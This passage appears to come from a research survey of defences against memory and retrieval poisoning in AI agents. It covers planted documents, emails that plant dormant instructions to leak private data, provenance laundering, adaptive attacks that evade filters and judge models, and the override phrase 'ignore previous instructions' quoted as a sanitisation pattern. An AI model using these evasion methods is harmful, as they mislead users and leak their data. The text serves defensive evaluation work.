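Mohanty and colleagues had predicted that genuine documents would look more consistent than planted ones until half the retrieved documents were planted. They measured this crossover at a planted share of 0.21 on Natural Questions, 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. They also tried to predict the crossover from how similar the documents in each group were, but the formula failed on MS MARCO, so a designer would have to measure it for each collection.

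To see what followed, they bypassed the ingest screen and controlled the number of planted documents among the five. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Planted documents | Attack success rate | Average agreement among models | Questions on which the vote discarded a genuine document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
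| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Attack success rises steadily, with no sudden jump at the 0.21 crossover. Consistency starts to favour the attacker at that point, but the source labels and the models' own knowledge still provide some protection.

In the last row, the models agree slightly more than they do without an attack, and they are nearly always wrong. All three read the same false documents, so their agreement reflects how consistent those documents are. Mohanty and colleagues call agreement "anti-correlated" with correctness, but in the rest of the table agreement falls as the attack succeeds more often. Their results do show that high agreement can't distinguish a clean set of documents from a completely poisoned one.

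Their explanation for the extra failures on Natural Questions is also uncertain. They say that the trust ranking puts the genuine documents last, so the vote discards them when the models disagree. But in the controlled test, with two planted documents, the vote discarded a genuine document on only one question, and with three or more it never did. It discarded genuine documents most often when there was no attack, because the models sometimes disagreed about genuine evidence.

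### Isolating the evidence

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that "isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence." By isolation they mean reasoning from each document separately before combining the answers, as the earlier defence RobustRAG does. A planted document can then affect only the answer drawn from it. In TriShieldRAG, a planted document can change how every model reads the whole set and make other planted documents look more trustworthy.

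The experiment supports the claim about vendors better than the claim about isolation. Models from three companies failed together, which fits Yang's results for judges from different companies. But Mohanty and colleagues did not test an isolated version of their defence.

Isolation can stop a few planted entries from having more than their share of influence, but the defence still has to keep them in the minority. A-MemGuard examines each memory separately, but FARMA defeated it by planting enough entries to outnumber the honest ones.

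In the choir example, three models that read the same false notes would probably all put the rehearsal on Thursday. A useful check would draw on evidence outside those notes, such as the choir's own calendar.

### The same result in image classifiers

Researchers had found this problem in image recognition years earlier. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one against small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. The researchers attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked.

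One combination, feature squeezing, was designed so that its parts would cover different attacks. It reduces the number of colours to remove small changes spread over many pixels, and smooths the picture to remove large changes to a few pixels. It then compares the classifier's outputs on the original and simplified pictures, and flags the original if the outputs differ too much. Another combination used a general classifier and a group of specialists, each trained on classes that classifiers often confuse under attack. The last one joined three detectors that different teams had built, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it.

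Warren He and colleagues defeated all three defences. They measured how far the altered picture was from the original and compared this distortion with the amount needed to defeat simpler systems.

| Combined defence | Comparison | Extra distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, handwritten digits | Colour reduction alone | 23% |
| Generalist and specialists, handwritten digits | An ordinary classifier | 81% |
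| Three detectors, small colour photographs | No detector | 60% |

He and colleagues judged that the changes were still very small. On colour photographs, an attacker needed less distortion to get past the complete feature-squeezing system than to get past colour reduction alone, so the combination did not reliably make attacks harder.

Even if attacks designed against one defence rarely fool the others, an attack on the whole stack may not be hard to find. Pictures designed against one of the three detectors fooled each of the other two only about 20% of the time, yet He and colleagues succeeded when they designed pictures against all three at once.

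*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful. It agrees that two or three image defences are unlikely to work against every kind of attack, but argues that the defences in a larger, more varied group can complement one another. It trains many classifiers, each on pictures altered in a different way, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. Adding classifiers makes an attack harder, provided that the same change does not fool most of them.

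### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of testing to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including protective instructions, extra training, separate filters and hidden test signals. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

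MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. An adapted attack raised that rate to 96%. PIGuard resisted better than the three other filters in the study, but the attack still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem", and that their attacks also worked against combined guardrails. However, their main experiments attack each defence in isolation, so they support the claim that published results for single passes are too optimistic much more strongly than any claim about how much protection a particular stack would add.

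The study also shows the limits of automated attacks. More than 500 people took part in a competition to break the defences. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the competitors together succeeded in all of them. Even if an automated search with a given method and budget finds no attack on a stack, a person might still find one.

### Adaptive tests of memory defences

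Several studies from 2026 do the same for defences that protect agents with memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a document that an assistant reads, and who uses it to try to make the assistant save a false memory about its user. One defence was prompt hardening, which adds protective instructions to the assistant's prompt. With this defence, 6.2% of attempts planted a memory on Kimi-K2.6 and 0.4% did on DeepSeek-v4. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the shares rose to 64.6% and 21.8%.

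These figures cover only the planting step and a single defence, but they show how much less effective a memory pass can become when the attack changes, and how much that drop depends on the model behind it.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) gives evidence of a weakness shared by several layers. Its attack, MemGhost, makes planting a memory look like a coherent part of the agent's work. This hides the signs that input filters, specially trained models and action monitors all rely on. MemGhost had an injection success rate of 49% against MetaSecAlign. A stack of all three kinds of defence could therefore have a high joint miss rate, even though each layer works at a different stage.

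A language model used as a pass can itself be attacked. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a defence with two such models, a manager that keeps a private record of what the user wants and a judge that approves or rejects the agent's actions. The paper compares attacks on each part with an attack on both, though it doesn't test memory poisoning, because the record belongs to the defence. Against the version without special training, the original attack succeeded 0% of the time. The success rate was 25% when the attacker targeted the manager, 12.5% when the attacker targeted the judge, and 37.5% when the attacker targeted both.

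The original 0% was misleading because the untrained defence rejected nearly everything and the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. The adapted results show a different problem. If the judge relies on the manager's record, it is not a fully independent check, and corrupting the record can be enough to get a harmful action approved.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for the defender. The attacker sends an email that plants a dormant instruction in an email assistant's memory. When the user later discusses a subject such as health or tax, the assistant sends the user's private details to the attacker. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in up to 85% of cases on GPT-5-mini and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

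For each topic, memory system and defence, Das and colleagues ran a separate search for a better attack, with up to 40 rounds of eight new candidates each. They then tested the resulting attack in a separate environment. Four memory defences kept attack success between 0% and 5% in most configurations, and the most restrictive kept it at 0% in all of them. This is good evidence that adapting the attack doesn't defeat every memory defence. But the defences' effects on the assistant's usefulness varied widely, and human attackers might do better than the automated search.

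A defence's rank under a fixed attack may not hold under an adaptive one. In a like-for-like test reported in *SMSR*, a consensus check modelled on A-MemGuard let through 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for SMSR's own defence. *SMSR* nevertheless argues that its defence is safer against a persistent attacker, a claim the fixed test cannot settle. The paper's reasoning is that such an attacker could learn what passes the consensus check but could not predict which random groups of memories SMSR would use.

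### Does a stack raise the attacker's cost?

A defender may reply that a stack can be useful without stopping every attacker. If it forces attackers to spend more time, use a less effective attack or learn how the defence works, some will give up. *ER-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on long-term memory, suggests for this reason that systems should make several independent checks before updating a memory. This is a suggested direction for future defences, not a measured result.

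The reply is strongest for unsophisticated attackers, such as a company that plants promotional memories with a ready-made tool. A test with fixed attacks correctly measures how well a defence stops them, as long as it uses the same attacks they do. TriShieldRAG would stop nearly all attackers who used PoisonedRAG's original passages. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but still consider detectors useful against some unsophisticated attacks.

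This benefit may not last, because an adapted attack can spread as the original did, through a tool that someone else has updated. One skilled person may therefore do the adapting for many other attackers. The change that defeated TriShieldRAG's ingest screen worked on all 500 documents without further adjustment, and Pulipaka and colleagues designed a template that an attacker can reuse with many documents and false memories.

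Some evidence suggests that evasion makes an attack less effective. On Natural Questions, the adapted attack on TriShieldRAG succeeded 56% of the time with no defence, compared with 79% for the original. Mohanty and colleagues say that the change "costs the attacker nothing", but although it takes no extra effort, it lowered the success rate here. An attacker who chose the better of the two attacks in each case would succeed 79% of the time against the undefended system and 62% against the full defence. The defence therefore lowers the attacker's best success rate by 17 percentage points on Natural Questions, and by four on HotpotQA, from 89% to 85%.

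That measures an attacker's loss more fairly than comparing both systems under the adapted attack alone. It probably still overstates the defence's effect, because Mohanty and colleagues made only the simplest adaptation they could think of, and a better one might recover the lost effectiveness.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, found a similar trade-off with a filter for document retrieval. The filter removes passages that receive an unusually large amount of attention, which is the weight a model gives to each part of the text when writing its answer. A few planted passages need a strong influence to outweigh many genuine ones, and that influence tends to show. Attacks designed to hide this influence succeeded at most 35% of the time.

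The result depends on most of the retrieved passages being genuine and agreeing with each other about the answer. It also covers only one filter, so it shows that an attacker may have to choose between hiding and being effective, but not that adding more filters makes the choice harder.

The effort a stack adds for an attacker depends partly on the feedback the attacker gets. Suppose three independent passes each let through one wording in ten. An attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can test each pass separately and combine the solutions, about 30 may be enough. If the passes instead all let through the same wordings, the attacker needs only about ten attempts, as with a single pass.

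Many published tests give the attacker plenty of feedback. Nasr and colleagues, for example, gave their automated search the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider sending an email would not normally see. They also assumed that attackers had large computing resources, and say that they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so their success rates don't refute the claim about attackers' effort. But one of their results suggests that keeping a defence secret adds little protection. Their attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

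A test of whether the full stack forces attackers to spend more effort would run attacks with the same budgets against the undefended agent, the strongest single pass and the full stack, and report the success rate at each budget. The comparison with the strongest pass matters most, because that pass may account for all of the added effort. The nearest existing comparisons show small or inconsistent gains. One compared feature squeezing with colour reduction alone, and the other compared a set of six jailbreak safeguards with the strongest of the six. Neither measured an attack on agent memory.

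## What added passes cost in lost memories and effort

Attack success rate alone can't rank combinations of defences, because an agent that remembers nothing can't act on a planted memory. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) compares an empty memory with several defences on MPBench. With an empty memory, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 0.0% of attack cases on GPT-5.6-terra and 0.2% on GPT-4o-mini. Four of the defences left attack success higher, at 13–25% on the first model and 27–48% on the second.

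A defence can also make an agent safer by stopping it from doing its job. In a test reported in *ZoneClaw* (2026), a defence called ClawGuard cut successful attacks to 0 of 15 in both versions of one scenario, but the agent completed its task in only 9 of 15 trials in one version and 11 of 15 in the other. The safety result is also uncertain, since 0 of 15 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 20%.

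An average measure of usefulness can hide a serious loss in one capability. Das and colleagues report both the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean over seven capabilities of their assistant. The harmonic mean drops sharply when any one value is low. If a defence left six capabilities at 90% and one at 5%, the ordinary mean would be 78% and the harmonic mean 26%.

### Four defences with no attack to stop

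Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the drawbacks of four defences when nobody is attacking. The test used the first 150 turns of five conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations with questions about them. Bhowmik kept 255 questions that either could be answered from those turns or called for the agent to decline, and ran every condition three times. The memory system, questions and judge were the same in every condition. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite served as the agent and also made the decisions for the two defences that need a language model.

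- Sanitisation searches each turn for eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions".
- The provenance check blocks turns that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks the model whether each turn is suspicious and blocks it if so.
- The reranker asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory, without showing it the user's question, and drops the memory if not.

| Condition | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
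|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 points | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Provenance check | +0.8 points | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories |
| All four | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 9 turns and 101 memories |

The table gives each defence's use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as a percentage of the undefended agent's. The stack's 4.5% equals the sum of the figures for the individual defences. No condition was detectably less accurate than the undefended agent, but the test could have missed a small loss. The 95% interval for the reranker's difference in accuracy runs from −2.6 to +3.8 points.

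The 4.7-point gain is probably not a benefit of anomaly detection. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed the memories that the agent extracted from later turns. Such changes can affect accuracy substantially by themselves. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 6.1 points with sanitisation and 9.1 points with the provenance check, although neither had blocked anything.

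The reranker's harm is easier to see in the memories it dropped than in the accuracy figures. It dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories and found only two whose content gave any reason to distrust them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but dropping them turned a right answer into a wrong one only three times. An agent often has other memories that support the same answer, so the loss may go unnoticed until a question depends on a single memory.

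The experiment is a mild test of whether false positives add up across stacked passes. LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from, so the provenance check treated every turn as the user's and could not block any. Sanitisation searched friendly conversations for attack phrases. In effect, Bhowmik stacked two active passes, one of which blocked three turns per run. False positives can add up only if the harmless entries include some that the passes are likely to mistake for attacks.

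*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that a detector flagged every harmless session in which the agent recalled a memory and then sent a message. The detector looks for this sequence because a memory attack needs it to leak data, but an agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team does the same thing. The earlier false positive rate came from sessions with poisoned memories in which no data leaked, so it did not cover ordinary use.

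### Implementation faults that look like results

An earlier version of *The Price of Safety* reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the reranker's decisions, and the agent's answers whenever the reranker was on, had come from GPT-4o-mini instead of the intended model. Without any defence, switching to GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two thirds of the reported drop. Adding the reranker with GPT-4o-mini still in use lowered it by another 1.5 points, which could be chance.

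In a leave-one-out ablation, this fault would make the effect of a change of model look like an effect of the reranker, because removing the reranker would also restore the intended model. The error could be much larger for attack success than for accuracy. In the *SAFE-Mem* comparison, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 26.7% of the time on GPT-5.6-terra and 49.8% on GPT-4o-mini, so an unnoticed switch between those models would look like a pass that changed the attack success rate by 23 percentage points.

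Bhowmik's earlier code also treated failed calls as approvals, recording the turn as benign or the memory as trusted if a model call still failed after several attempts. In one surviving run, this happened to 2 of 320 reranker decisions after 149 server and rate-limit errors. A pass that would stop half of all attacks stops only 40% if a fifth of its calls fail this way, and in an ablation the pass would look weak even though the unreliable connection was at fault. The full stack makes the most calls, so it may reach a provider's rate limit when the smaller versions don't. Removing a pass could then appear to do no harm, or even to help, because the remaining passes fail less often.

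Another fault arose only when the defences ran together. Each defence was a layer of software wrapped around the next, and the reranker worked only if the memory store was directly beneath it. In the stack, another defence was there instead, so the reranker raised an error on every question. The error stopped the program, so Bhowmik noticed the fault and fixed it before the reported runs.

If the code had ignored the error and passed the memories on, the reranker would have worked alone but done nothing in the stack. It would have shown a solo gain and no removal loss, just as a redundant pass would. If the code had instead returned no memories, the stack's attack success rate would have been near zero because the agent would have had nothing to read.

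Two other faults affected the memories. The memory system, Mem0, includes the current date in its memory-extraction prompt, so the same conversation produced different memories on different days. Running the baseline and the stack on different days therefore compares different memories as well as different defences. An earlier choice of model also extracted only 82 and 67 memories from two conversations that later produced 309 and 282, and no error message appeared. If an attack's planted entries are among the missing memories, the attack's measured success without defences falls, and every pass appears to have no effect.

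The automatic scorer also mislabelled some refusals. Of the 52 responses it marked as failures to decline a question, 17 were correct refusals in wording it didn't recognise. A pass that only changed how an agent phrased its refusals could therefore have appeared to make the agent less reliable.

Logging the model, the number of failed calls and the number of blocked entries for each run would expose most of these faults. A further check, suggested by Bhowmik's two inactive passes, is to compare the baseline with a pass that is switched on but can't block anything. The two should give the same results, and any difference indicates how much the results vary for other reasons.

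### A screen that refused none of 360 false memories

In *Utility Under Attack*, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi tested Aegis, an open-source memory system from the author's own company, by planting false entries in its store. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a language model wrote a false answer and three short exchanges that stated it. One user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, and the false answer was 15. These 360 entries lowered the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi did not try to optimise them, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

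Before storing an entry, Aegis checks its format, searches it for secrets such as passwords, looks for patterns typical of injection, and can use a language model to judge it. This pipeline caught 83.2% of indirect injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in content from tools, but it refused none of the 360 false memories.

The results for each stage help explain the gap. Before the language model stage, the pipeline caught 155 of the 250 injections. The secrets detector caught all 155, because those attacks contained text that looked like login details, and the injection rules caught none. A sentence that gives the wrong number of playlists contains neither a secret nor an instruction, and a screen that reads only that sentence cannot check the number.

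Karunanidhi, like Dash and colleagues, concludes that this is a limit of screening by content alone, but it doesn't apply to every check at the write step. A check that compares new entries with trusted older ones can use evidence about the number of playlists, and the consistency check that Gao and colleagues tested stopped most direct attacks.

Screening also flags harmless text. The abstract of *Utility Under Attack* reports the recall of 0.832 alongside a false positive rate of 1.5% on harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks, but the two figures come from different configurations. Adding the language model stage raised recall from 0.62 to 0.832 and the false positive rate from 1.5% to 3.5%. Two commonly used detectors flagged 42.8% of the same sentences, so an agent protected by either could have trouble remembering a conversation about security. The first three stages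 take tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for those detectors, while the fourth, the language model stage, adds a call to an outside model.

### Adding trust to similarity

When screening fails, Aegis relies on a provenance weight at retrieval. It labels each entry by the channel through which it arrived and ranks entries by a sum,

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + smaller terms,

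where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversation and 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages and tool output. With the other terms equal, an untrusted entry outranks one from the user's conversation only if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ.

Aegis shipped with wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. Because the planted entries echoed the wording of the questions, they had an average advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. This exceeded the margin, so they still ranked higher. Accuracy was 31.7% with the weight and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

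Karunanidhi then tried wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45, which raises the margin to 0.544. This corrected weight brought accuracy up to 47.5%, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose the choir's secretary emails a genuine change of rehearsal day. The email has a similarity of 0.9 to the user's question and a trust of 0, while an old note from the user about choir robes has a similarity of 0.5 and a trust of 0.7. The corrected weights give

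email: 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.405

old note: 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.470.

The note about robes ranks higher. With the shipped weights, the email would score 0.54 and rank above the note, at 0.405, but so would a false email with the same similarity.

The agent retrieves 15 entries, so one old note can't displace the email by itself. But each question in the experiment had about 250 stored exchanges, and enough of them were moderately similar to fill all 15 places. Two further experiments measured the effect.

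| Entries labelled untrusted | Accuracy, no provenance weight | Accuracy, corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Planted entries only | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Planted entries and about a fifth of the irrelevant conversation | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine entries that contain the answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the second row, most untrusted entries were harmless and the weight still helped, which counters the objection that it works only because the label identifies the attack. However, those harmless entries were also irrelevant, so part of the gain came from clearing away distractions.

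In the last row, the corrected weight prevented any of the needed evidence from being retrieved for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually said that it didn't know, which is safer than repeating a false entry. But an attacker who only wanted to make the agent forget could do so by getting genuine information labelled untrusted, without adding any false entries.

Planted entries from the original attack still filled 8.8% of the retrieval slots under the corrected weight, down from 20%, although Karunanidhi describes the weight as a "hard exclusion filter". The same weight had removed all the genuine untrusted evidence in another experiment. Some planted entries probably got through because the attacker had written them to match the questions.

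### A cap on untrusted content

Karunanidhi argues that no value of wₜ would work in these conditions. Any weight large enough to overcome an attacker's advantage in similarity would also exclude genuine untrusted evidence, because similarity varies among ordinary entries by about as much as that advantage. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting the share of retrieved places that untrusted entries can take, and reserving some places for them. The limit would stop an attacker from using extra similarity to take more than the permitted share, and the reserved places would stop trusted entries from pushing out all the untrusted ones.

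Nobody has tested this cap on Aegis, and the existing results suggest that its level would be hard to set. Without a defence, all three entries that the attacker had planted for each question were retrieved, taking 20% of the 15 places, so a cap of 20% would have blocked none of them. In the experiment with untrusted evidence, genuine untrusted entries took about 51% of the places. A cap low enough to hinder the attack would therefore have removed most of those entries, though some questions might need only one of them.

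The cap also doesn't determine which untrusted entries fill the permitted places. If the secretary's email and a false one compete for a single place, the place goes to the one closer to the user's wording, and the attacker can choose the false email's wording. The cap keeps untrusted entries from crowding out trusted evidence, but the agent still needs another way to tell the two emails apart. The cap also depends on correct source labels, which signed provenance is meant to secure.

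*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a different limit, setting an entry's trust to the lower of its source and content scores so that confident wording can't make up for a doubtful source. This addresses the fault in Sunil and colleagues' defence, where planted entries with plausible justifications received full trust. But a system that added this trust score to a similarity score would face the same problem of choosing a weight.

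### Usefulness with and without an attack

The corrected weight in Aegis beats the no-defence baseline under attack, but it performs disastrously when there is no attack and the needed evidence is untrusted. A stack of defences therefore needs to be compared with the baseline both with and without an attack. Bhowmik's results cover only the case without an attack, so they can't show whether the extra tokens provide any protection.

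How to weigh the two results depends on how often attacks happen. If a share b of questions involves poisoned memory, a stack improves average accuracy when

b × gain under attack > (1 − b) × loss without an attack.

In Saidi's MutMem ablation, the stored labels raised accuracy by 25 points under attack and lowered it by 3 with clean memory. If these figures are exact, the labels raise overall accuracy when more than about 11% of questions involve poisoned memory (3/28). But the 3-point loss could be due to chance, so the true threshold could be anywhere from zero to well above 11%. A designer who expects attacks to be rare therefore needs to measure the loss with clean memory more precisely than the gain under attack.

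This calculation counts every wrong answer equally. If a planted entry could make the agent send money or private records to an attacker, the stack may be worth having even when attacks are much rarer. Measuring the stack with and without each pass gives the same comparison for that pass, and could justify removing one that stops a few attacks but regularly withholds memories the user needs.

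## Records of origin and proofs as an alternative to many partial passes

Passes that evaluate a memory by its text share a weakness, because a well-written false entry looks like a true one. Several such passes may therefore all miss the same entry. The alternative is to base an entry's authority on where it came from, which an outsider can't change by rewording it. Supporters of this approach also offer mathematical proofs, which could in principle cover attacks nobody has tried yet.

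### How much the text reveals

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied three agents that write company reports from a shared document store. The attacker uploads one document, styled as company policy, that tells the agents to include customer or patient numbers in reports where data protection rules forbid them. Two of four safety classifiers, including one trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged none of the 70 test documents at any stage. A third, WildGuard, flagged 14% of the documents on upload, but it flagged four out of five plain commands with the same aim. Five commands are a small sample, but the difference suggests the policy wording got the documents past WildGuard.

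A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had a language model score memories for malice from 0 to 100, and varied the score at which the defence blocked them. The test used 81 attacks with a disguised origin and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
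| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4% | 33% |
| 20 | 19% | 85% |
| 50 | 22% | 89% |
| 75 | 26% | 100% |
| 100 | 56% | 100% |

The judge stopped every attack only at the threshold that also blocked every legitimate action. But lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 more than halved attack success without blocking any legitimate action, so the text still contained useful evidence.

*SMSR* offers a proof that no fixed filter can guarantee protection if it decides only from an entry's text and the user's question. The argument is that an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text that contains a false claim. The argument holds for filters that accept any fluent, relevant text, but a filter that rejects everything is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The theorem also doesn't cover checks that compare an entry with other memories.

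### How an entry loses its origin

A source label on each incoming text isn't enough, because agents rewrite what they read. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow in future. The agent summarises this as the user's workflow, and later treats it as something the user wanted. On one set of tasks, the summaries made outside content look like the user's in at least 96% of cases, even where few of the attacks succeeded.

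In another test, 93% of attacks succeeded without a defence. A content filter reduced this to 20% but blocked half of the legitimate actions. In a second set of attacks, which used indirect wording and split up the content, 93% succeeded with or without the filter.

Louck describes three ways to disguise a memory entry's origin. The agent may rewrite untrusted text as its own note, a trusted tool may return text that the attacker supplied, or the attacker may plant several entries that appear to confirm one another. The first two can defeat defences that follow an entry's derivation history, the record of the earlier texts it came from. Rewriting can break the link to the original text, and the attacker's text may be correctly recorded as the output of a trusted tool.

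### How TMA-NM decides what an entry can authorise

Bhowmik sorts memory defences by whether they work when an agent writes a memory, reads it or acts on it. Louck's defence, TMA-NM, records an entry's origin when the agent writes it and enforces the consequences when the agent acts on it.

A monitor outside the model labels each memory entry by the channel it arrived through. Only entries from the user or an authenticated tool can authorise an action. Outside content is labelled untrusted, and anything the agent derives from it keeps that label, including summaries and the output of any tool that received the content.

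Before a consequential action such as a payment, the monitor checks the origin of the critical value, for instance the account to be credited. If the value came from an untrusted entry, the agent needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action.

In the choir example, the false note would remain untrusted after the assistant summarised it. If changing the calendar counts as consequential, the assistant could book Thursday only if the user approved or if, say, the choir's calendar and the rehearsal hall's booking system both confirmed it. But TMA-NM only restricts actions, so the assistant could still answer Thursday if the user just asked which day the rehearsal was. Louck reports that planted entries influenced answers under every defence in the comparison.

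### Three theorems about a small model

Louck's theorems describe a simplified agent with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement that two trusted sources agree.

- If a defence relies on content or on a derivation history that the attacker can disguise, some sequence of steps leads to an unauthorised action. For example, the attacker plants an entry, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent later acts on it.
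- If TMA-NM doesn't record an entry's origin when the agent writes it, an unauthorised action is possible.
- If TMA-NM does record the origin and applies its rules for confirmation, no sequence of steps leads to an unauthorised action.

For the third theorem, Louck used a program to examine all 3,270 states that the simplified agent can reach, and to check that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that the second check extends the result to any number of entries and sessions.

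The third theorem holds largely by construction, because the simplified agent can act only when the safety condition already holds. The second theorem shows that TMA-NM needs its record of origin, but not that every defence needs one. The proofs are still a useful check that the rules leave no gap, provided their assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the monitor always labels the channel correctly. The attacker also must not control either the user's approvals or two independent trusted sources, and the monitor must know which memory supplied the critical value. In one supporting study, Louck identified that memory by matching text, but acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by obscuring the value.

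### What the benchmark adds to the proofs

Louck compared TMA-NM with three other types of defence on eight models. In the main test, no attack succeeded against TMA-NM in 192 trials of each kind, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed without asking the user: confirmed by trusted sources | Legitimate actions allowed without asking the user: unconfirmed |
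|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content trust score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation history | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking of data within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 68% for two of the existing types of defence is the same as the no-defence baseline, so they gave no measurable protection against disguised attacks. This follows from the rules that Louck wrote to represent them. The content defence allows an action if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree, and the disguises meet these conditions. These rules are simplified versions of published defences, and the language model judge did much better, letting through 26% of disguised attacks at a threshold that allowed every legitimate action. So 68% is probably too pessimistic for a good content pass, although the judge's test used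 only three of the eight models.

Louck also rebuilt four published attacks, which is better evidence because other researchers designed them. The attacks succeeded 38% of the time without a defence, 12% of the time with a language model judge, and in none of 1,152 trials with TMA-NM.

In TMA-NM's ablation, removing the record of origin returned attack success to the no-defence baseline. Removing the route for trusted confirmation left attack success at 0% but reduced the agent's usefulness from 96% to 77%. TMA-NM was the most effective defence in the benchmark, but it would therefore fail the leave-one-out test that usually accompanies claims of defence in depth. Relying on one strong check can be reasonable, but in this design nothing else stops the attack if that check fails.

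### SMSR combines signatures with random samples

SMSR's signatures are also a record of origin. When the agent saves a memory, a server uses a secret key to compute the signature from its text, session and time. The check doesn't depend on how an entry is worded, so it also stopped unsigned entries written to evade content filters.

Signatures don't stop an attacker who uses the agent normally, because the server signs whatever the agent saves. In one test, the attacker planted entries only by talking to the agent, and a signed false entry reached the retrieval candidates in all 150 trials. MutMem's signed labels have a similar limit, since a signature shows that nobody has altered a label but not that the label is correct.

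SMSR's second component, which limits such attacks, retrieves more memories than it needs, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the defence returns an answer with the most common label.

Comparing the meaning of the answers matters because a false claim tends to produce nearly identical answers, while honest answers vary in wording. In the 15-trial run with the misleadingly low attack success rate of 13%, choosing the most common wording instead of the most common label raised the attack success rate to 93% on the same answers.

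The two components complement each other, because signatures stop large numbers of unsigned entries that would overwhelm the sampling. Their coverage probably also overlaps, since sampling ignores signatures and would presumably stop some attacks with a single unsigned entry too, but *SMSR* doesn't test sampling alone.

### What the certificate guarantees

SMSR's certificate is an upper limit on attack success for a given number of poisoned entries among the retrieved candidates. With one poisoned entry among 11, a random sample of five contains it with probability q = 5/11, or about 45%. The attacker needs it in at least three of the five samples, and the chance of that is

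10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵ ≈ 41.5%.

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the model gives the attacker's answer whenever a sample contains a poisoned entry. The limit therefore holds no matter how persuasive the entry is.

| Poisoned entries | Candidates in total | Certified limit | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
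| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

An attacker who plants three entries in a small store almost completely defeats the defence, as the certificate predicts. Bringing the certified limit below 10% for three entries would take 57 candidates. The certificate is therefore useful only if something else, such as a cap on how much each user can write, keeps the number of planted entries low.

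The proof has a gap because it assumes that the attacker needs a majority of the votes, while the algorithm returns the most common of three labels. With five samples, two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth has the third label, so the certified limit holds only if ties never go to the attacker. With seven samples, three malicious answers could win outright if the remaining four split evenly between the other two labels, although the proof assumes that the attacker needs four.

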